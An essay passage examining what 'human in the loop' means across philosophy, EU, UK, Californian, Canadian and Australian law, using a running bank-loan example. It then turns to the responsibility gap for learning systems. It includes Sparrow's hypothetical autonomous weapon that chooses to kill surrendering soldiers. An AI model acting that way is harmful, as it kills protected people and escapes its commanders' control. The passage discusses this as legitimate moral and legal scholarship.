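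DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about adaptive cruise control. A driver is in the loop if the process includes steering the car and switching the system on, but only on the loop if the process is keeping the right speed and distance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Defense Department to give up the loop concept, also discusses an unmanned aircraft that would fly alongside a human pilot, who "calls plays" for it. He doubts that calling a play puts a football coordinator in it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. By contrast, James Baker, whose book *The Centaur's Dilemma* DiNapoli quotes, holds that a human is always in the loop because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Baker and Rasmussen could agree about every fact of a mission and still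 disagree about whether a human was in the loop, because they start the process at different points.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories depend on what one counts as a single process. A bank could exploit this by defining the process as "dealing with this month's 10,000 applications". That process cannot finish without the officer, so the bank could advertise a human in the loop for the whole month, including the 9,000 letters that nobody saw.

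A defender can reply that the question determines where the process begins and ends. The applicant is asking about her own application, so the process runs from the arrival of her file until the letter takes effect. What the officer did for other people is irrelevant, and so is the committee's meeting last year. With the missile, we usually want to know who chose to attack this aircraft, and the pilot did. If the missile's radar picked up an airliner instead, nobody chose to attack the airliner.

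This reply works for most of the cases above, but less well when a system carries out a long task in which no single outcome is clearly the decision. For example, the unmanned aircraft might leave its mission for a few minutes to deal with a threat to the pilot. DiNapoli expects such cases to become more common as general-purpose AI replaces separate tools for each job.

### A signature is enough

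Baum and Laux count a person as a gate if an outcome cannot take effect without that person's endorsement, "however routine" the endorsement is. A clerk who must stamp every refusal is therefore in the loop, even if the clerk never reads the files. A duty manager who reads every refusal with care is not in the loop if the refusals take effect without the manager's endorsement.

DiNapoli regards this as a basic defect because the concept sets no minimum quality for the human's part. He writes that it makes no difference whether the person is awake or asleep at the switch. This is truer of switches than of gates, since a sleeping clerk would hold up the letters, although an inattentive one would still let them through. His example is an Army system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A former operator said that the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon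 to engage, with very little time to react. Some critics say that people in this position are really out of the loop, but on the causal definition the operator is a gate if the gun has to wait for the button.

DiNapoli also borrows a list of nine roles for humans in the loop from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. These include correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing the system down, taking the blame and being a "warm body" kept on to preserve a job. The same signature could serve any of these purposes, so the applicant cannot tell from the phrase "a human in the loop" which one it serves.

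Baum and Laux would answer that they are describing causal positions and that a gate is not necessarily an overseer. An overseer, in their sense, is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, and can substantially reduce the risks. They think being a gate makes overseeing harder, because the officer is then part of the process that needs overseeing. Her judgment may also not be independent. After ten years of reading scores, she may have learned to judge risk in line with the model's scores, so her second opinion partly repeats the first. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person at a higher level who looks at patterns across many cases.

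This defends the definition well, but it leaves a problem for the rival view. The moral reasons for wanting a person were attention, mercy, a hearing and a willingness to take responsibility for the decision, and requiring a signature guarantees none of them. Anyone who wants a human in the loop for those reasons has to add a condition about what the person does, much as defenders of the wider loop had to add conditions about what people anticipated.

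Focusing on the person at the end can also misplace the blame. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy investigated and blamed the crew, and later charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a press report that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. The sailors were in the loop, and the case shows how people looking for the human in the loop can stop at the operators and overlook the designers. It does not show that the designers decided to turn the ship.

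DiNapoli would ask whether a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. He accepts that people can do some of this during development and testing, and he admits that this is not far from Baker's position.

### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor itself. In a control loop, like the heating system's, the path returns to where it started, and without a return path there is no loop for a human to be in. A decision system takes in information from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to flow back to each of them. The bank's software, for example, draws on payslips, credit records and old loans, but the bank sends its letter to the applicant.

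They call the careless use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Writers and sellers use the phrase to present a product in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. The bank that advertises a human in the loop on the basis of one application in ten would be an example. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the human helps with training or with decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect.

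The point about the return path is only partly right. The bank eventually learns which approved borrowers repay and can use the results to improve the model. But it gets no such feedback when it mistakenly refuses someone, and refusals are probably the decisions that most need checking.

The causal definition does not depend on the loop metaphor, which Baum and Laux also distrust. We can ask whether an outcome needed a person's contribution without picturing a loop. DiNapoli and the essay in Providence object for a different reason: the phrase "human in the loop" takes the machine's task as given and then finds a place for the human. They would define the human's task first and then ask where a machine could help. That is sensible advice for designing a new system, but an applicant cannot use it to find out whether anybody took part in refusing her.

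### Counting the questions

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define "human in the loop" precisely using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, write down a question and receive an answer from an outside source, called an oracle. The theory does not specify how the oracle works. Here the oracle is a human, who need not be right or even consistent. A question counts as a "real query" if different answers can send the program along branches that do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The human can also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the machine without output, but this option does not make a query real.

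The number of real queries then determines the type of set-up:

- With none, the human does "trivial monitoring". The machine computes a fixed function of its input, and the human can only let it finish or stop it.
- With exactly one, whose answer becomes the output, the human performs an "endpoint action". In technical terms, the machine many-one reduces the problem to the human.
- With more than one, and possibly no limit fixed in advance, there is "involved interaction". This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult the oracle repeatedly.

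When a route planner shows a driver one route to accept or reject, the driver's role is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes, the driver's choice is an endpoint action, and if the driver and the planner work out the journey together, they are in involved interaction. The mathematics does not capture everything that matters to the driver. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) routes, but nobody could read a list that long.

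At the bank, the classification depends on what happens when the clerk declines to stamp a refusal. If the letter stays in the tray, the clerk is doing trivial monitoring. If the bank then approves the loan, the clerk has answered a real query and performed an endpoint action. Baum and Laux's test treats both cases alike, because neither lets a refusal go out without the stamp. Chiodo and colleagues treat trivial monitoring as a kind of human *on* the loop, so a clerk who can only block letters is in the loop under Baum and Laux's test but not under Chiodo and colleagues' account.

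Under Chiodo and colleagues' model, an officer who answers real queries by tossing a coin is as good an oracle as one who reads the files. To address this gap, they add a list of what can go wrong, based at first on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Failures can come from the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Trivial monitoring is especially prone to fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An endpoint action depends heavily on the interface, because the person makes one judgment with no backup. Involved interaction gives the person the most power, but many small exchanges can look like engagement without changing the result much.

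Chiodo and colleagues apply the list to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed, and had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its developers had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as fast as a person can react. The driver, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five categories and object to legal liability falling on the driver rather than the company. They class the set-up as trivial monitoring, but a driver who can brake and steer seems able to do more than stop a computation, so their formal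 categories evidently need some interpretation too.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, but they think it has a drawback. Each real query shows the person something about what the machine is doing, so more queries make the outcome easier to explain, but they also make it harder to tell whose contribution led to a bad result. With a single decision at the end, it is fairly clear what the human did. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. If the bank's software is deterministic and records the officer's answers, the bank can rerun the case with one answer changed to see whether it affected the result. But a different answer may lead to questions that nobody asked the officer, and the bank would then have to guess what she would have said.

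### A rule for coding incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 incidents in which AI systems did harm with the risks that companies had disclosed to US investors. Language models labelled the incidents from database records and news articles. One question in the paper's codebook is who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. Under the codebook, an organisation has a human in the loop only if a person reviews each case. If it applies an automatic procedure, such as a threshold, to every output, the human is out of the loop. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, even if they might have noticed the error. A separate label, "human support", covers a person's own acts in which the system is a tool.

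A codebook can show that a usage is workable, but not that it is right. Under this one, the 9,000 automatic letters clearly had no human in the loop, whatever the risk committee did last year. The clerk's case is less clear. The codebook describes a human in the loop as somebody who "approved or executed" the outcome case by case, which the clerk did, but the rule for organisations requires somebody who *reviews* each case, and the clerk reviewed nothing.

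Applied to the bank, the three schemes give these results:

| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software refuses the applicant, and a committee can revise the threshold each quarter | On the loop (anticipatory) | Out of the loop | Out of the loop |
| A manager can block a refusal within a day | On the loop (synchronous) | Trivial monitoring | On the loop |
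| A clerk must stamp each refusal unread, and can only hold it back | In the loop | Trivial monitoring | Unclear |
| An officer reads the file and decides | In the loop | Endpoint action | In the loop, or human support |

None of the three puts the committee in the loop, and all recognise that the officer takes part in the decision. They disagree most about the clerk. An applicant would probably agree with Chiodo and colleagues, because the clerk could have delayed her refusal but could not have given her the loan.

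## What the law counts as human involvement

A law that gives people rights against fully automated decisions would protect nobody if choosing the data, the target and the threshold counted as taking part in each decision, because no decision would then be fully automated. Legislators have therefore had to reject that reading, at least for their own purposes. Most arguments in court are about how much a person has to do once the system is running.

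### "Based solely on automated processing"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

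The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision based solely on automated processing. Its drafters presumably knew that people write credit software, so "solely" cannot mean that no human was involved in the system at any stage. The bank's automatic refusals are therefore solely automated, regardless of what its risk committee decided last year.

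Someone who thinks a human is always in the loop could fairly reply that this settles only the meaning of a phrase in a statute. The GDPR still holds the bank responsible for the refusals, even though no employee saw the files, because the bank is the "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data. EU law therefore accepts that people can be responsible for a decision in which nobody took part.

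National regulators, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, wrote in guidelines revised in February 2018 that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under these guidelines, a refusal is still solely automated if a clerk must stamp every refusal unread, even though the clerk counts as a gate under Baum and Laux's test.

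### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

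A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. In December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court held that it is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The Court worried that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender generally could not supply it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. So the Court treated the calculation itself as the decision. The score counted as solely automated even though people at SCHUFA had designed the formula.

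The judgment makes it harder to hide an automated decision behind an employee in another company. It is less clear how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score to count as the decision. If the bank bought its scores from an agency, the 1,000 borderline applications would probably be the least likely to count as automated decisions, because a risk between 9% and 11% gives the loan officer little reason to approve or refuse, so she has to look at something else. If she simply refused everyone above 10%, the score would be the decision for those applicants too.

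In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court considered what such a person can find out. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

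This helps the bank answer for a decision. The bank could tell an applicant with a 14% risk that she would have got the loan if she had owed €3,000 less, and she could then check whether the debt on her record was hers. The explanation would describe how the bank's criteria applied to her, but it would not mean that anybody had considered whether to lend to her.

### Two employees in Kraków

Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud by drivers, and it had deactivated several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. When the drivers sued under Article 22, Uber replied that its decisions were not solely automated, because specialists in Kraków had examined the cases and two of them had to agree before the company deactivated anyone. The district court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021.

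In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that the human part in the disputed driver deactivations was much more than purely symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side before the deactivations, and Uber had said too little about what its reviewers did and what qualified them to do it.

If Uber described its process accurately, either of the two employees could have saved a driver's account by disagreeing. The appeal court wanted evidence that they had used this power to judge the case. It sensibly expected Uber to provide that evidence, since a driver in London or Lisbon cannot know what happens in an office in Kraków.

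### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under the existing exceptions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

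The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted some of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Article 22 proposal from an early compromise draft in *The Digital Omnibus*. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who favours reform and regrets the outcome, describes a compromise of 21 May 2026 that keeps part of the rewrite but returns to the "right not to be subject". In that compromise, the point about contracts remains only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide interpretation but does not bind as an article does.

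The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and that talks cannot start until it does. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

The dispute is mainly about when solely automated decisions are lawful. The recital in the Council of the EU's text of May 2026 still uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing" and treats a decision "by a human" as an alternative to an automated one. If designing a system made its decisions human, the two would not be alternatives.

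### Designers under the British test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament put the same test into the *Data Protection Act 2018* for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Under both laws, anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that a described kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement, which can change how the law classifies a whole class of systems even if they work the same way as before.

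The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the guidance was still a draft in June. In the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO states that a human "merely designing or building an automated system" does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO reasons that design happens long before anyone makes decisions about real people, so it cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome.

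The conclusion is clear, but the reason needs some qualification, because the risk committee did influence the outcome for the applicant with a 14% risk when it chose the threshold. However, it could not look at her application and change the result because of something in it. The ICO's other requirements make this distinction clearer. The reviewer has to assess the decision before the organisation applies it, take the relevant data into account, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the discretion to alter the outcome. This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. A duty manager who reads 50 of the day's 800 refusals is meaningfully involved in at most 50 of them.

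The draft mentions people who design or build a system and people who only enter data, but not those who configure one, for example by setting the threshold. By the ICO's reasoning, they should not count either, because they also act before the applicant appears. However, the ICO does not regard every automatic outcome as a decision by the system. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a human made the decision and the system only applied a simple rule.

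Article 22 descends from a 1995 EU directive. In 1992, the European Commission explained that a draft of that directive did not cover a cash machine that refuses money to somebody who has exceeded her credit limit, because the machine does not evaluate her personality. The ICO similarly looks for an evaluation or analysis of personal information. It gives the example of a lettings platform that analyses people's letting history, ratings and behaviour to decide whether they may let expensive properties.

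The regulator does not count design as human involvement, but it accepts something close to it for simple rules. This is reasonable where the people who set a rule could see what it would do. Someone who excludes a type of card knows which customers the shop will turn away, much as the tenant with a standing order knows how much rent the bank will pay. The bank could not rely on this exception for its simple-looking rule of refusing everyone above 10%, because the rule applies to a score that comes from a model's analysis of the applicant.

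Some systems would be harder to classify. Suppose the bank replaced its model with a points table written by its managers, which gave two points for three years in the same job, one for owning a home and so on, and refused anyone who scored below six. The managers would have chosen every weight, but the table would evaluate the applicant. The draft does not clearly settle which of these facts matters more. The exception is also awkward because a person whom a crude rule excludes may have fewer rights under these provisions than one whom a careful model refuses, although she may have more reason to want somebody to look at her case.

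### California and Canada

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for "automated decisionmaking technology" that businesses use for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

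To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A designer who never sees the output for a particular person does not meet these conditions, and neither does a clerk who approves outputs without reviewing them.

Earlier drafts of the Californian rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the human uses as a key factor. The final version leaves this out. An employer whose recruiter reads each application but relies heavily on a score could therefore fall outside the Californian rules, whereas under *SCHUFA* the score might itself be an automated decision.

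Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private companies like the bank, and covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. A department first answers a long questionnaire that puts the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects on people are hard or impossible to reverse.

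At those higher levels, the designers' work does not count as human involvement, because the directive requires a human to make the final decision. It does not specify how carefully that person must consider each case, so an official who accepts every recommendation in ten seconds could claim to have made the final decision. The department would still have to meet the directive's other requirements, such as testing the system and explaining its decisions.

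### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

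The Act lists models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank and its software supplier would both have duties. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The postponement was in a separate part of the omnibus package, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

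Under Article 14, design prepares for human involvement but does not replace it. The article does not generally require a person to take part in each decision. A duty manager who watches the day's refusals and can halt them might be enough, if she has the means to notice problems. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. So the bank could comply with Article 14 and still be making solely automated decisions under Article 22, and would then have to satisfy both.

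The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in a 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, that human oversight can create a false sense of security if the overseer lacks the information, time or authority to intervene. The Supervisor also argued that good oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system. The warning applies to designers too, because they determine much of what the overseer can see and do.

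### Whether there is a decision at all

Under the laws above, a machine can produce a decision, and the question is whether a human took part in it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to consider whether there had been a decision at all.

Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest on it and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter saying that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 if he paid by the end of January 2015. The letter described this figure as including the interest. He borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake, and that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to cancel it.

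Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official had not considered the question and concluded that he would cancel the interest, so Pintarich had no decision to rely on.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt as government departments automated more of their decisions, often with no human involved until somebody asks for a review. He also objected to letting an authority send out something that looks like a decision and later disown it because of what had or had not gone on in an official's mind.

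The majority's test is the strictest version of the view that each decision needs a person, and it shows a danger of that view, which is that people may have nothing to enforce or challenge if nobody thought about their case. Under this test, the bank's 9,000 automatic outcomes would not be decisions, including the approvals that people were counting on. The majority looked for a conclusion in the mind of the official who handled the matter. Whoever wrote the template had presumably thought about its wording, but had not reached a conclusion about Pintarich's interest.

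Kerr's approach and some Australian statutes avoid this result without relying on the fiction that a human considered the case. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the responsible official, the Secretary, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. This rule makes the Secretary answerable for the outcome but doesn't imply that a human decided the case, since the Secretary may never have heard of the person concerned.

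### The incentive to add a reviewer

Outside Canada's directive and the AI Act, most of these tests are all-or-nothing. A person affected by a solely automated decision gets special rights to information, human intervention or a challenge. Those rights don't apply if a human was sufficiently involved, because the legislator assumes the person has already received what the rights were meant to secure. Organisations therefore have a reason to add a reviewer to avoid these rights, even if they don't want the decisions reviewed.

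A cursory check can take far less time than a real review. Suppose a loan officer needs 15 minutes to read a file properly. Reading the bank's 9,000 automatic cases would take 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each would finish in 25 hours. If a regulator accepted the clerk's check as human involvement, the bank could avoid the rules on automated decisions in about one ninetieth of the time a real review would take, and the applicants would gain almost nothing.

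Regulators know this, so they ask about authority, competence and attention, but these are hard to check from outside. The bank can easily show that the clerk had permission to change a refusal and had attended a training course. It is much harder to establish whether the clerk considered anything in the ten seconds. A low number of changed outcomes does not prove that the clerk was inattentive, since a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also change few. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part, which should help, although a clerk can tick a box marked "reviewed" without considering the case.

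Some evidence suggests that organisations already overstate human involvement, whether deliberately or not. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered information from more than 30 employers about their use of automation in recruitment. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, many of them described their tools as supporting human decisions, but the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions. The employers volunteered, so the finding may not be typical, though firms with more to hide were probably less likely to take part.

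*SCHUFA* weakens the incentive by treating a score as the decision when the human who receives it nearly always follows it. Canada's directive weakens the incentive further, because the directive still applies when a department adds an official at the end. It therefore also puts duties on departments whose officials do read the files. That seems justified for decisions with serious effects, since an applicant may need an explanation of a score just as much when a person has relied on it.

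## Whether learning systems break the chain of responsibility

A court can order the bank to remedy an unlawful refusal without finding that any employee did anything wrong. Blame is harder to assign because it must fall on someone who deserves it. Some philosophers argue that when a system learns, there may be no such person. Its makers and users helped cause the harm, but they may have an excuse that the makers and users of ordinary machines lack.

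### When somebody deserves blame

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle doesn't know she is doing so, and is to blame only if she had some reason to check.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) explains how people normally apply these conditions to machines. The manufacturer hands control to the operator by describing in the operating manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers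 a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole. The technician did nothing wrong, so society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
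2. Some machines change their own rules while in use, in response to what they encounter.
3. What such a machine does in a given situation therefore depends partly on events after it left the factory, which its makers could neither predict nor control.
4. The operator is no better placed. No manual can list what the machine will do, and supervision is often impossible because the machine is too fast, has more information than the operator, or works where no expert is available.
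5. So for some harms neither the maker nor the operator is responsible, and the traditional rules offer nobody else.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
7. So there is a responsibility gap, and it will widen unless people change their moral practice and their laws.

One example is a group of lifts in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. If a conference takes place on the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to leave idle lifts there and stop doing so afterwards. But it might leave an executive waiting on that floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average in the long run, but could not have known what the lifts would do for this passenger. The system's designers also cannot remove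 every error, because a system that learns by trial and error would then stop learning.

Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. Somebody who writes a program line by line can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read, so its makers have to test it to find out what it does. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date. In genetic programming, a computer even writes the code, by varying programs and selecting among them.

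If the software company trains the bank's model once and then freezes the weights, the bank can enter any applicant's details and see the result before it sends a letter, even though nobody understands the weights. The argument applies much better to a model that retrains itself every night on the latest repayments. Even then, the bank could test each new version in the morning and go back to the old one if something looked wrong. Letting the model update without such a check would be a seventh human choice, along with the data, the threshold and the rest.

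*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) defines a responsibility gap in a way that explains why the lifts create one while the loss of the vehicle on Mars is only an accident. There is a gap if a machine that can decide and act, but cannot be morally responsible, does something for which nobody is responsible, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A lift attendant who left the executive standing there for half an hour would have been responsible for the delay. The Mars case leaves no gap because the sandstorm was not acting in place of a person.

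### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an airborne weapon with advanced artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The weapon knows that they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, such as the military burden of guarding prisoners. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for who or what is responsible when the weapon does it.

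- **The programmer.** Negligent programmers would be to blame, but these may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. A weapon that learns from experience can also make choices that nobody predicted or encouraged. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and Sparrow agrees that this officer is responsible if they do. But the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine what it does, and at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair.
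- **The machine.** To hold a machine responsible, people must be able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move others to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be capable of this.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but do not understand enough to answer for what they do.

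The elimination matters because Sparrow thinks a just war requires that somebody can be responsible for each death. He argues that soldiers owe their enemies at least that much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. This requirement allows for a few accidents, but not for a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible, so Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

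This conclusion seems to give us someone to blame. If it is wrong to send a weapon into battle because nobody could answer for what it does, then an officer who knows this and sends it anyway does wrong and can be blamed for it. Sparrow says something similar about anti-personnel mines, whose users show contempt for whoever happens to be killed. He could reply that the officer is to blame only for launching the weapon, while the victims' relatives wanted somebody to answer for the massacre.

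Sparrow's argument also covers less than its title suggests. He considered the autonomous weapons of 2007 to be still like artillery, so the officer remained responsible for them. A model that estimates the probability of default has no purposes of its own and is presumably more like the artillery than the child soldier. For systems of this kind, the argument that learning breaks the chain of responsibility has to rest mostly on Matthias's claim about prediction and control.

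### Choosing to use something unpredictable

Defenders of the view that a human is always in the loop can reply that people can be to blame for choosing an unpredictable machine, because that choice can be reckless or negligent. A person is reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good enough reason. She is negligent if she fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person in her position would have noticed. Neither requires her to foresee the particular harm. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is reckless even if she doesn't know whom they will hit.

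Matthias imagines a robotic dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child and injures him. He asks whether this was an unforeseeable development for which nobody is responsible. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the gallop, but the manufacturer knew that the dog would experiment with ways of moving, and would do so in homes with children. Limiting its speed would have been an obvious precaution. In a note on the lifts, Matthias partly accepts this point, writing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

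Himmelreich develops the reply for commanders. He proposes that a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave an order and would not happen otherwise. A commander who orders a weapon to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets controls whether it might bomb somebody, but not whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it would have attacked another target, or none. Himmelreich compares her to a killer who runs a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

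Unlike the killer, the commander has good intentions, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue. A rescue leader sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision to take that risk and may owe the families an apology, but she deserves blame only if she was reckless or negligent.

Himmelreich describes the outcome under the commander's control as "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", with the weapon deployed in either case. One or the other must happen once she launches it, so controlling this outcome amounts to controlling whether to launch. His argument still holds, because launching creates the risk, but the description leaves out how large the risk was and whether she had any way to find out. He deals mainly with control and says much less about knowledge, the other half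 of Matthias's case.

On this view, the bank's risk committee must answer for running a system that will refuse some people who would have repaid, even though it did not choose which people. Matthias rejects a statistical answer like this. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error in a particular lift, so he thinks it doesn't help identify who is responsible. I think Himmelreich's argument is more convincing where the risk is of a known type. People routinely hold surgeons and airlines accountable for how they manage risks without expecting them to know which operation or flight will go wrong.

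The reply is weakest where nobody could have known of the risk. Suppose the bank tests its model carefully and checks every update. A large employer then changes its payroll software, and thousands of long-serving employees appear in the credit records as new starters. The model refuses 200 of them before anyone at the bank notices a week later. Nobody there was reckless or negligent, so the staff have a good excuse for that week. The excuse weakens as the harm repeats, and if the bank took two years to notice, somebody would be to blame for failing to look.

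### Whether there is a gap at all

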